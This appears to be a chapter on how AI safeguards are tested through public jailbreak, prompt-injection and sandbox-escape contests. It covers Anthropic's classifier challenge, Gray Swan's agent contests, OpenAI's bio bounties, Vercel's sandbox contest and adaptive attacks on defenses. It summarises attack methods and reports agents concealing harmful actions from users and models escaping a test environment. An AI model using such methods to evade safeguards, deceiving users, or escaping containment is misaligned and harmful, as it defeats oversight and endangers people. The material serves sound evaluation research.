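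Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, used the jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic called Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline because he had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question and change the method substantially for some of the others. Andres Aldana also passed every level. HackerOne, the bounty platform that partnered with Anthropic on the contest, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that two of the four winners used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had advertised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 because it decided to reward Senft-Grupp and Aldana as well.

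The successful attackers used ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for suspicious words, and prompt injection. None of these was a new class of attack.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Leike had given the same figures for messages and hours on February 9, so those two totals may leave out the end of the contest. Anthropic's chart shows 339 users passing the first question, which suggests that the participant count leaves out everyone who tried but didn't pass it.

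The grader, a Claude model that compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards, made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. About 1% of the refused submissions on that question would have passed with a better grader. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and most of the people affected ran it again themselves. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two users who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and the number of winners stayed at four.

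Anthropic points to two ways in which its demo was easier than real misuse. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and update the defense once it found a weakness.

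Both points are fair, though neither makes the demonstration a worst-case test. Real attackers have no deadline and can keep a working method secret, so the developer may not know there is anything to patch. Attackers also don't need a method that meets Anthropic's definition of universal.

### Should partial jailbreaks count?

On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection. Participants in the prototype bounty had already found such partial jailbreaks, but a headline that mentions only universal jailbreaks omits them.

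Anthropic defends the criterion with a threat model in which a person without scientific training uses a language model to do what normally takes an expert. Such a person needs help with nearly every step, can't fill in missing details and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Only a universal jailbreak meets all these needs, because it effectively removes the model's safeguards.

Anthropic quantifies the argument with a deliberately simple mathematical model in which making a weapon takes a series of independent steps that must all succeed. An attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. The best participant in the prototype bounty got full answers to six of the ten questions, so Anthropic assumes that the guarded AI model gives full detail at 60% of the steps and half the detail at the rest. The chance of completing one step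 with the guarded model is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the guarded one.

Anthropic presents this as an illustration, since real steps depend on one another and an attacker can ask again when something fails. The result also depends heavily on the number of steps. For someone who needs help with only three, the same formula gives 86% with the unguarded model and 46% with the guarded one. A trained chemist stuck at two or three points could benefit substantially from a partial jailbreak. The universal criterion therefore suits a claim about novices, while Willison's objection applies most strongly to attackers who already know most of what they need.

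The demonstration exposed another weakness in the criterion. Two winners got detailed answers to all eight questions by using different methods for different questions, rather than a universal jailbreak. Those answers are equally useful to an attacker whether they came from one method or several. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous only because the attacker can use it on more questions with little extra work.

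A contest can avoid most of this dispute by reporting partial results next to the main one. Anthropic did this in part by publishing how many users passed each level of the demo. But it kept the universal criterion for its products. When it deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its protections did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, in a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic made the distinction again in June 2026, when it described a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as "narrow, non-universal," as Willison noted at the time.

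### What the demo established

The universal jailbreak proved that a member of the public could completely defeat that version of the classifiers within a week. Anthropic had written in advance that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, so the result was consistent with its published claim, though it would have refuted a claim that the classifiers were sufficient by themselves.

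The five days without a full pass are some evidence that the system was hard to break. Hundreds of people had shown they could get past at least one level, and nearly all of them got stuck further on. The strength of this evidence is unclear because all four full passes came after Anthropic added the prizes. The attackers may only have needed more time, or the money may have attracted better ones.

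The demo did not show that a system this hard to break was also pleasant to use. Anthropic's account of the results gives no refusal rate for the demo's classifiers, and the 0.38-point increase in refusals came from the separate automated test. The demo also did not cover biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The next-generation classifiers

Anthropic kept testing the older design, this time with eight questions covering all four kinds of weapons, and it did worse than the demo might have led people to expect. In 695,000 queries, attackers found 13 of what Anthropic calls high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get answers to at least six of the eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight. Their discoverers reported spending an average of 27 hours each, which is a useful correction to the demo's figure of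 3,700 hours, a total for the whole crowd of the kind Schneier distrusted.

One classifier read the question and the other read the answer, and the attacks exploited this separation. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. Such attacks also make the model less capable. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Anthropic because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

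The new system, which Anthropic presented in January 2026 as Constitutional Classifiers++, has a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Running this "exchange classifier" on every conversation took 50% more computation than the older pair, so Anthropic put a lighter check in front of it and sent on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required.

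| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Real traffic refused | Added computing (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

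Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The new system clearly costs less and is probably more robust, although too few vulnerabilities were found for precise comparisons. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The higher reward and extra help should have made attacks easier, which counts in the new system's favor, but the new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones.

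The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier system is used as the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05% in the final one. The older design in the table refused 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The word "universal" is also used inconsistently. The 2025 paper defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. In the 2026 paper, Anthropic defines it as one that works on "a majority of target queries" but says nobody found one, on the grounds that no attack answered all eight. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version answered at least six of the eight, which is a majority. A developer can avoid this confusion by stating in the rules how many questions a universal jailbreak must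 answer.

The bounty results also understate what the best attackers can do. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes another case, in which government testers built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal. For the two-stage version, it would therefore have been true to say that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bounty, but not that nobody had found one at all.

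### Rewriting "our model is jailbreak-proof"

Suppose a company wants to announce that its model is jailbreak-proof. The claim doesn't specify a model version, harm or attacker, and no test could confirm it. The company could also dismiss almost any successful jailbreak by saying that the answer wasn't dangerous or that the trick worked only once.

The company should choose the numbers based on the decision the test is meant to inform. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to do this. The developer uses red teaming to estimate how much effort an attacker needs, models how many would-be attackers that effort would deter, and sets a threshold for acceptable risk. If ten hours of extra work would deter hardly anyone, a defense that holds for ten hours isn't worth announcing.

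With the blanks filled in, the company's claim might read as follows:

> From March 1 to March 31, no participant will find a single method that gets version 4.2 of our public chatbot, with all its safeguards, to answer six or more of eight listed questions about chemical weapons. An answer counts if two outside chemists agree that it contains at least half the important details that the same model gives without safeguards. Participants may use any prompts and automated tools and as many chats as they like, but may change only the question from one attempt to the next. Software errors in our product count as breaks. We will not change the system or ban participants during the test. In the same month, the safeguards will block at most 0.1% of harmless requests from ordinary users and at most 5% of a published set of harmless chemistry questions, and add at most 5% to our computing costs.

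The company would also promise to publish how many participants answered each question by any method, so that readers who share Willison's concern can judge the partial breaks. Critics could dispute any of the numbers, and might reasonably want a longer test or a stricter limit on refusals. But everyone would know on April 1 whether the claim had come true. It could fail in several ways, for example if one participant found a method that worked on six questions, or if the classifier turned away one chemistry student in ten.

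## Recruiting attackers and giving them reason to try

If a system survives a month of public attacks under well-written rules, it may be strong, or the people who could have broken it may not have tried. An organizer can't make skilled attackers take part, but it can decide who may enter, how much they can win, what they know about the system, how quickly they find out whether an attack worked, and whether they may talk about it afterward. Gray Swan AI, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, has made these decisions several times for its Arena, a website where people compete for money by attacking AI models. Its papers on two of the contests describe in unusual detail who took part and how hard they tried.

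### Open entry and the 2025 agent challenge

The main argument for open entry is that nobody knows in advance who will be good at attacking models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best attacker on the original Arena, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Requiring security credentials would probably have kept this person out. But an open contest also attracts people who try a few tricks and leave, which inflates the number of participants that the organizer can advertise.

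The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the Arena's challenge for AI agents, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Agents built on 22 models worked in 44 simulated settings, and participants tried to make them leak private data or take forbidden actions. Participants could chat with an agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of user sessions and direct chat in 5.7%. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model for every type of target behavior.

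The attackers' skill hardly matters with results like these, because the successful attacks refute any claim that one of these agents always follows its rules. Skill matters much more when a system does well, as a few did in Gray Swan's next big contest.

### The indirect prompt injection contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues in March 2026, reports the results of a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection alone. The contest covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final message. The bakery's agent, for example, would have to double the flour order and then tell the owner that it had bought the usual amount.

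| | Agent challenge, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The website gave each model a random false name for each participant, so nobody could seek out a famous model or one with a reputation for weakness. The model each participant saw first was also effectively random.

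Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results and against Opus in 13 of them. The other four scenarios belonged to a pilot round.

Testing many models at once also partly addresses the worry about recruitment. A low success rate against a single model could mean that the attackers were unskilled. Here the same crowd, with the same rules and prizes, broke Gemini more than 1,600 times, so incompetence can't explain why they broke Opus only about 60 times. The weaker models serve the same purpose as the one-pound books on Mayo's scales. They show that the attackers could find weaknesses of a certain difficulty, but not that they would have found harder ones.

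The ranking has some limits. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off any classifiers that normally protect their models, so the rates describe the models and not the products people use. For most models, it also switched off the extended reasoning they can do before answering. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest and commented on its design and on the paper, though random names and automatic checks make it hard for a sponsor to tilt a contest like this.

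### How unevenly the participants worked

The contest was mostly a test by its 50 most active participants, who accounted for about 88% of the activity. If that share holds for attempts, they averaged nearly 4,800 each, while the other 414 people averaged about 80.

Some of the most important discoveries came from individual participants. Gray Swan looked for universal attacks, which work in many scenarios with only a sentence or a few words changed. The largest family, which presents the whole situation as a simulation, contained 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. One participant wrote all of them, and several models would have looked safer if that person had not taken part.

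Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. They conclude that success rates differed because of the models and not because of uneven attention. This is probably right for the large differences, but the number of attackers doesn't show where the best 50 spent their time. Gemini received 19,600 attempts and Opus 12,000. If the attempts on Opus were spread evenly, each scenario received only about 320, which isn't many for the 24 scenarios in which Opus never failed.

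The number of successful attacks on each model also grew at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest. Growth would have slowed if the attackers had been running out of ideas, so they could apparently still find ways to break even the strongest models when the prizes ended.

An organizer can easily publish the share of attempts made by the top ten participants and the hours they spent on each target. A reader would learn more from these figures than from the total number of participants.

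### How much the prizes pay for

Both contests offered about $86 in prize money per participant, which would buy about 40 minutes of a codebreaker's time at the $125 an hour Schneier gave in 1998. The average is misleading because most of the work came from a few people who could hope to win much more. But professional attackers have better-paid options. At Pwn2Own, a contest for finding unknown flaws in software, organizers paid $1,298,250 for 47 flaws over three days in Berlin in May 2026, and the winning team received $505,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The October edition in Ireland paid over $1.2 million, and its targets included AI infrastructure and coding tools (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*).

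Finding a jailbreak may take much less work than finding a flaw in a phone. In the last round of Anthropic's classifier bounty, the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and $35,000 is excellent pay for that time. But most participants found nothing serious, and a sensible person would consider the odds of success before deciding to take part.

How an organizer divides the prize money also affects which models people attack. In the 2025 agent challenge, some prizes depended on a participant's total number of breaks, which rewards staying with whichever model is easy to break. Others went to the first person to break a target, which rewards work on the hard ones. Without first-break prizes, a strong model might go unbroken mainly because participants can earn more by attacking weaker ones.

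### Fewer capable attackers in 2026

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, which was again on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios were due each week through November 2. Kahn's article appeared on the opening day, so it does not include results.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people were both able and willing to attack the best models than before. In 2024, contestants could break some open-source Chinese models within minutes, and they usually broke even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. Since then, developers have made their models much more robust, and the targets have changed from chatbots to agents, which are more complicated to set up and attack. The Arena's community still had about 15,000 members on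 the chat platform Discord, but Fredrikson said keeping them interested had taken a lot of work.

Fredrikson sells access to skilled attackers, so he has an interest in describing them as scarce. His explanation is still plausible, and it makes success rates harder to compare from one year's contest to the next. If the rates fall, the models may have improved, or fewer skilled attackers may have entered. An organizer can partly distinguish the two by including an old model with a known record in each new contest. If attackers do worse against that model than earlier entrants did, they are probably less skilled as a group.

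Gray Swan is also trying to train newcomers, with beginners' challenges and certificates. Fredrikson thinks that even an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

### What attackers know and how fast they learn

Participants in the injection contest knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation up to the point where the agent encountered their text, see which tools it had used, and know which harmful action to aim for. This makes it more impressive when an agent resists their attacks, and somewhat less alarming when an attack succeeds, since a real attacker might never learn enough to repeat it.

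For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to an attacker who gets one turn. That claim is too strong, because the rates include all the failed experiments that an attacker with a working attack doesn't need to repeat. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks against the Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again, so someone who has such an attack has much better odds than one in 200.

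Feedback is just as important. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked, read the agent's response, and ask for a verdict only when they thought it had worked. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and about one in eight of those passed. Somebody who plants a trap on a real web page may never see what the agent did with it, but a short contest without quick feedback would mostly test participants' patience. The contest may not be a valid test at all if the feedback is wrong, as it was from SDMI's faulty oracle.

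A developer that wants a severe test should therefore give the attackers it recruits more information and faster answers than real attackers would get. If it has to withhold anything, it should say so next to the result.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI tested its biology safeguards through its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). Researchers had to apply with their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited specialists it already trusted. The task was to find one prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers in a fresh chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first person to do this would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would receive $10,000, which partly addresses Willison's complaint about universal jailbreaks. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts,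 answers, findings and communications.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty for a later model, GPT-5.5, into a standing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The program continued with GPT-5.6, and testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. Applicants can now join at any time but still have to sign a secrecy agreement. The announcement doesn't give the number of questions in the challenge.

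A standing program has one advantage: an attacker with a new idea doesn't have to wait for the next contest. It is harder to judge whether $50,000 is enough. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary software. Finding software flaws is a different kind of work, but someone who can do both has reason to prefer it.

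### What outsiders learn when findings stay secret

OpenAI's July announcement gives no number of participants, attempts or winners, so readers can't tell whether ten people found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or nobody did. The higher reward doesn't show which is true, since a company might raise a prize because nobody had won it, because too few good people had applied, or because it wanted more of the useful reports it was already getting. The program may well make OpenAI's models safer, since the company can fix what the researchers find. It also gives the public evidence that OpenAI looks for jailbreaks, but it is not evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find.

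There are still good reasons for secrecy. A transcript of a winning attempt contains both the method and the dangerous answers. A developer can't always fix a model as quickly as a software bug, so the method might keep working for weeks after publication. It might also work on other developers' models. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Those attacks were prompt injections, and biology jailbreaks may transfer less well, but no single developer could fix everyone's models before a winner published.

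Secrecy also allows more thorough tests. In Gray Swan's private arenas, vetted participants under secrecy agreements sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. No responsible company would offer such models to the public.

These arguments support hiding the attacks and the answers, but not the totals. Anthropic also invited the participants in its 2024 bounty, yet it published how many were active, roughly how long they worked and how far the best of them got. Knowing that 113 reports came in doesn't help a terrorist. OpenAI could release the same figures and let winners say that they won.

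Gray Swan's contest shows a way to share attacks without publishing them all. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with open weights. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the complete data, so they can check the published rates directly. Outsiders still can't, because the public received only the software for the scenarios and 95 attacks that had worked on an open model, Alibaba's Qwen, but on none of the closed ones.

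### Vercel's sandbox challenge

In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel held a public contest to test the containment of Vercel Sandbox, its product for running code that customers don't trust, including code written by AI agents. Each customer's code runs in a small virtual machine meant to isolate it from the host computer and from other customers, and a firewall on the host limits the code's network access. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) links the contest to a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

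Vercel (2026) invited researchers to escape from the virtual machine or defeat the firewall between August 18 and September 1. It paid up to $50,000 per report. The million dollars in the headline was the limit on total payments, so an attacker deciding whether to spend two weeks on the problem should have considered the $50,000 figure instead. Vercel paid only for live demonstrations and excluded findings based only on reading code. It also promised to publish the techniques and fixes afterward.

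Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an AI model with no safeguards to test the sandbox. The model explored the system and built tools to attack it, but didn't escape. A company could have advertised this as a successful test. Once the contest opened, a team from the security firm pwn.ai found a serious flaw in only three days, its researcher Yibelo reports in *PwnEscape*.

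The flaw was in the networking code of the host's operating system, Linux. Code inside a sandbox could send specially made network packets to read the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed this on its live system. The team also crashed a host and took control of one, but only on its own machines, set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that no report in the contest showed anybody reading a customer's files or secrets. Its final tally listed one critical finding, and Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) relays a press report that the finding earned the full $50,000.

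The demonstration on the live system refutes the claim that code in the sandbox can't reach the host's memory. The evidence for a complete takeover is weaker, because a laboratory copy can differ from the live system. But crashing one of Vercel's hosts would have taken down every sandbox running on it. Outsiders can rarely complete a containment test on a live system without harming bystanders, so a laboratory result is often the best evidence available. In November, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported that researchers had used the same flaw to break out of Firecracker, the type of virtual machine that Vercel uses.

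The contest missed some flaws, or at least the public didn't hear about all of them right away. On October 12, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel's network filter that could let an agent send data to places it wasn't allowed to reach (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

Vercel's handling of disclosure compares well with SDMI's. The winner published a long technical account, Vercel published its own report, and Linux developers fixed the flaw for everyone. Disclosure was easier for Vercel than for OpenAI, since a software bug is fairly safe to describe once it has been fixed.

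### AI attackers and AI-written reports

When Vercel announced its contest, its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he also wanted to find out what the best AI models could do against real defenses, The Stack reported. The winning team's work partly answered that question, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reasoning about the code, while the team members chose the questions, directed the investigation and checked the results on machines they controlled.

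Tools like this should widen the pool of capable attackers, which would help organizers with Fredrikson's problem. They also make the usual measures of effort harder to interpret. Three thousand hours was a clearer measure when people typed every prompt themselves. Now one person can supervise many attempts at once, and a hundred participants who use the same AI model may all try the same ideas, so organizers should ask entrants which tools they used and publish the answers. The Arena's rules require a human to drive each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. This precaution is reasonable, but if it also stops people from leaving attacks to run overnight, the contest doesn't test a method that criminals can use.

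A contest can also test how good AI-assisted attackers are, by offering them a target with a known vulnerability. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* described such a challenge, meant to test the claim that AI makes these break-ins easy. A hacker got in and collected the reward.

AI also writes reports, and many of them describe flaws that don't exist. The software platform GitHub has split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, July 2026). The bounty platform HackenProof sorts 70% of its submissions without a human and aims for 85% by the end of 2026 (CoinLab, *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports*, 2026). Some reports do describe real flaws. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers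 as AI-assisted reporting grew (Abdullahi, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*, August 2026). OpenAI has planned an AI-powered search for flaws with outside researchers (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026).

A public test can mislead if an overworked employee or an automatic filter rejects a report of a real break, because the organizer then counts the system as unbroken. Vercel requires a live demonstration, which is a good defense because a report that merely sounds convincing earns nothing. This mistake is less of a problem in contests on the organizer's own website. Gray Swan's computers recorded each attack and checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, so participants didn't have to persuade anybody in writing.

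A bounty program that relies on written reports should at least publish how many it received, how many a human read, and how many rejected researchers appealed successfully. Restricting submissions from unknown researchers, as GitHub has partly done, saves staff a lot of reading, but a private program that selects people by their past reports excludes, for example, a talented lawyer who has never filed one.

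## Testing with attacks designed against the defense

A developer should attack its own system before it pays strangers to do so. The cheapest way is to run a *static test set*, a fixed list of known attacks used on every system. This makes systems easy to compare, but a defense can stop every attack on the list and still fail against someone who studies how it works. An *adaptive attack* is one designed or adjusted to beat the particular defense being tested.

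Suppose the bakery's owner collects 500 known tricks for getting secrets out of chatbots. She notices that they all contain the word "recipe", so she blocks every message with that word, and none of the 500 works anymore. Then a cousin gets past the rule by asking what goes into the cinnamon buns. The rule relied on a word that the cousin could easily avoid. A classifier trained on known attacks can make the same mistake less visibly, because it learns whatever those attacks happen to have in common.

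### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything but the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed this assumption for military ciphers in 1883, and security engineers have since applied it to systems of all kinds. Designs leak, employees change jobs, and a patient attacker can learn a lot by watching what the system blocks. An army can replace a stolen key in an afternoon, but a new design takes much longer.

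Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to AI defenses and also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. A secret design may well slow real attackers down, but a test in which the attackers don't know the design measures the combined effect of the defense and its secrecy, so the result can't show how much protection will remain once the design is known.

### Ten detectors, nine defenses, thirteen defenses

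Researchers in image recognition learned this from failures between 2017 and 2020. They were trying to stop *adversarial examples*, images that somebody has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a program mistake, for instance, a truck for a ship.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods of detecting such images. One caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attack took no account of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the detector as well, it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. They also tested what an attacker could do knowing how the defenders had trained the detector but without access to the finished version. They trained a substitute on other images and attacked that, and 98% of the resulting pictures also fooled the real detector,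 so keeping it secret had hardly helped.

Another detector seemed to work because the test images were digits surrounded by a border that is almost always blank. The usual attacks left faint marks on the border, which the detector picked up. An attacker who knew this could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The method detected nothing on photographs, which have no blank border.

The best of the ten ran each image through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and flagged images for which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They found that they had chosen a poor mathematical target for the attack, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported in good faith that this detector resisted an adaptive attack. The detector did force them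 to alter photographs about five times as much as before, but people still couldn't see the difference.

The next round concerned defenses that interfere with the attacker's calculations. An attacker who can see inside a network usually computes its *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, then computes the gradient again and repeats. Some defenses round the pixel values into coarse steps. This makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't tell which way to change the pixels, although images that fool the network still exist. Other defenses add randomness, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time it is computed, or pass the image through so many calculations that the gradient becomes too large or too small to use.

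Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading conference relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partly. They defeated the staircase by computing the slope as if it were a smooth ramp, and randomness by averaging over many runs. The designers of one randomized defense had called such an attack "computationally impossible", but it reduced the program's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

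Another team had combined a staircase with *adversarial training*, in which a network is trained on altered images until it classifies them correctly. The team reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the staircase. The two defenses that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their more modest claims held up. The better of the two still classified 47% of the altered images correctly.

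Hidden gradients can leave traces in the test results. Random guessing may find altered images that the gradient method missed, or an attacker with less access may do better than one with more. Sometimes the success rate stays the same even when the attacker is allowed to change the image much more. None of this should happen with a competent attack, because extra information and freedom can't make an attacker weaker. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that some defenses hide gradients without leaving these traces, so the absence of traces doesn't show that the test was sound.

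Hardly anyone tested new defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated thirteen recent defenses, most of which had already been through such tests. One defense deliberately made the network's output change in jumps. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack, but had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points near each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defense was so erratic that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until it was misclassified.

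The defenders had often tested their defense with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without considering how the attack needed to change. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original tests. Their effort went into understanding each defense, which they concluded nobody could automate.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

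When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defenses against fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote in October 2025 that testing had become worse than it was in image recognition a decade earlier. They retested twelve defenses of four kinds.

The attacks by Nasr and colleagues all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which work poorly on language because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. The second trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The third was a search in which a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts. In the fourth, human contestants wrote and refined the texts.

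Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The third, RPO, adds a passage optimized to prevent jailbreaks. RPO failed against 98% of the attacks by the trained attacker.

Three other defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The attacks succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that another team had already reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers by making just three changes to an attack used in the original evaluation.

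Four defenses are filters that look for attacks in the text the model reads. The last two defenses rely on a secret instead. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and rejects the text if the word doesn't come back. The trained attacker got past it every time. MELON secretly runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent tries to take the same action again, hidden instructions must have caused it. On Meta's Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how MELON worked. With a full description, the rate rose to 95%, because the attacker could write instructions that applied only in the first run.

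Seven of the twelve can be compared on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent worked through simulated office and travel tasks from AgentDojo, a public test set. The fixed attack was the standard text that comes with AgentDojo, and the search had up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success | Tasks completed |
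|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard did best, but an agent that used it completed only about half as many tasks as an unprotected one. The medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

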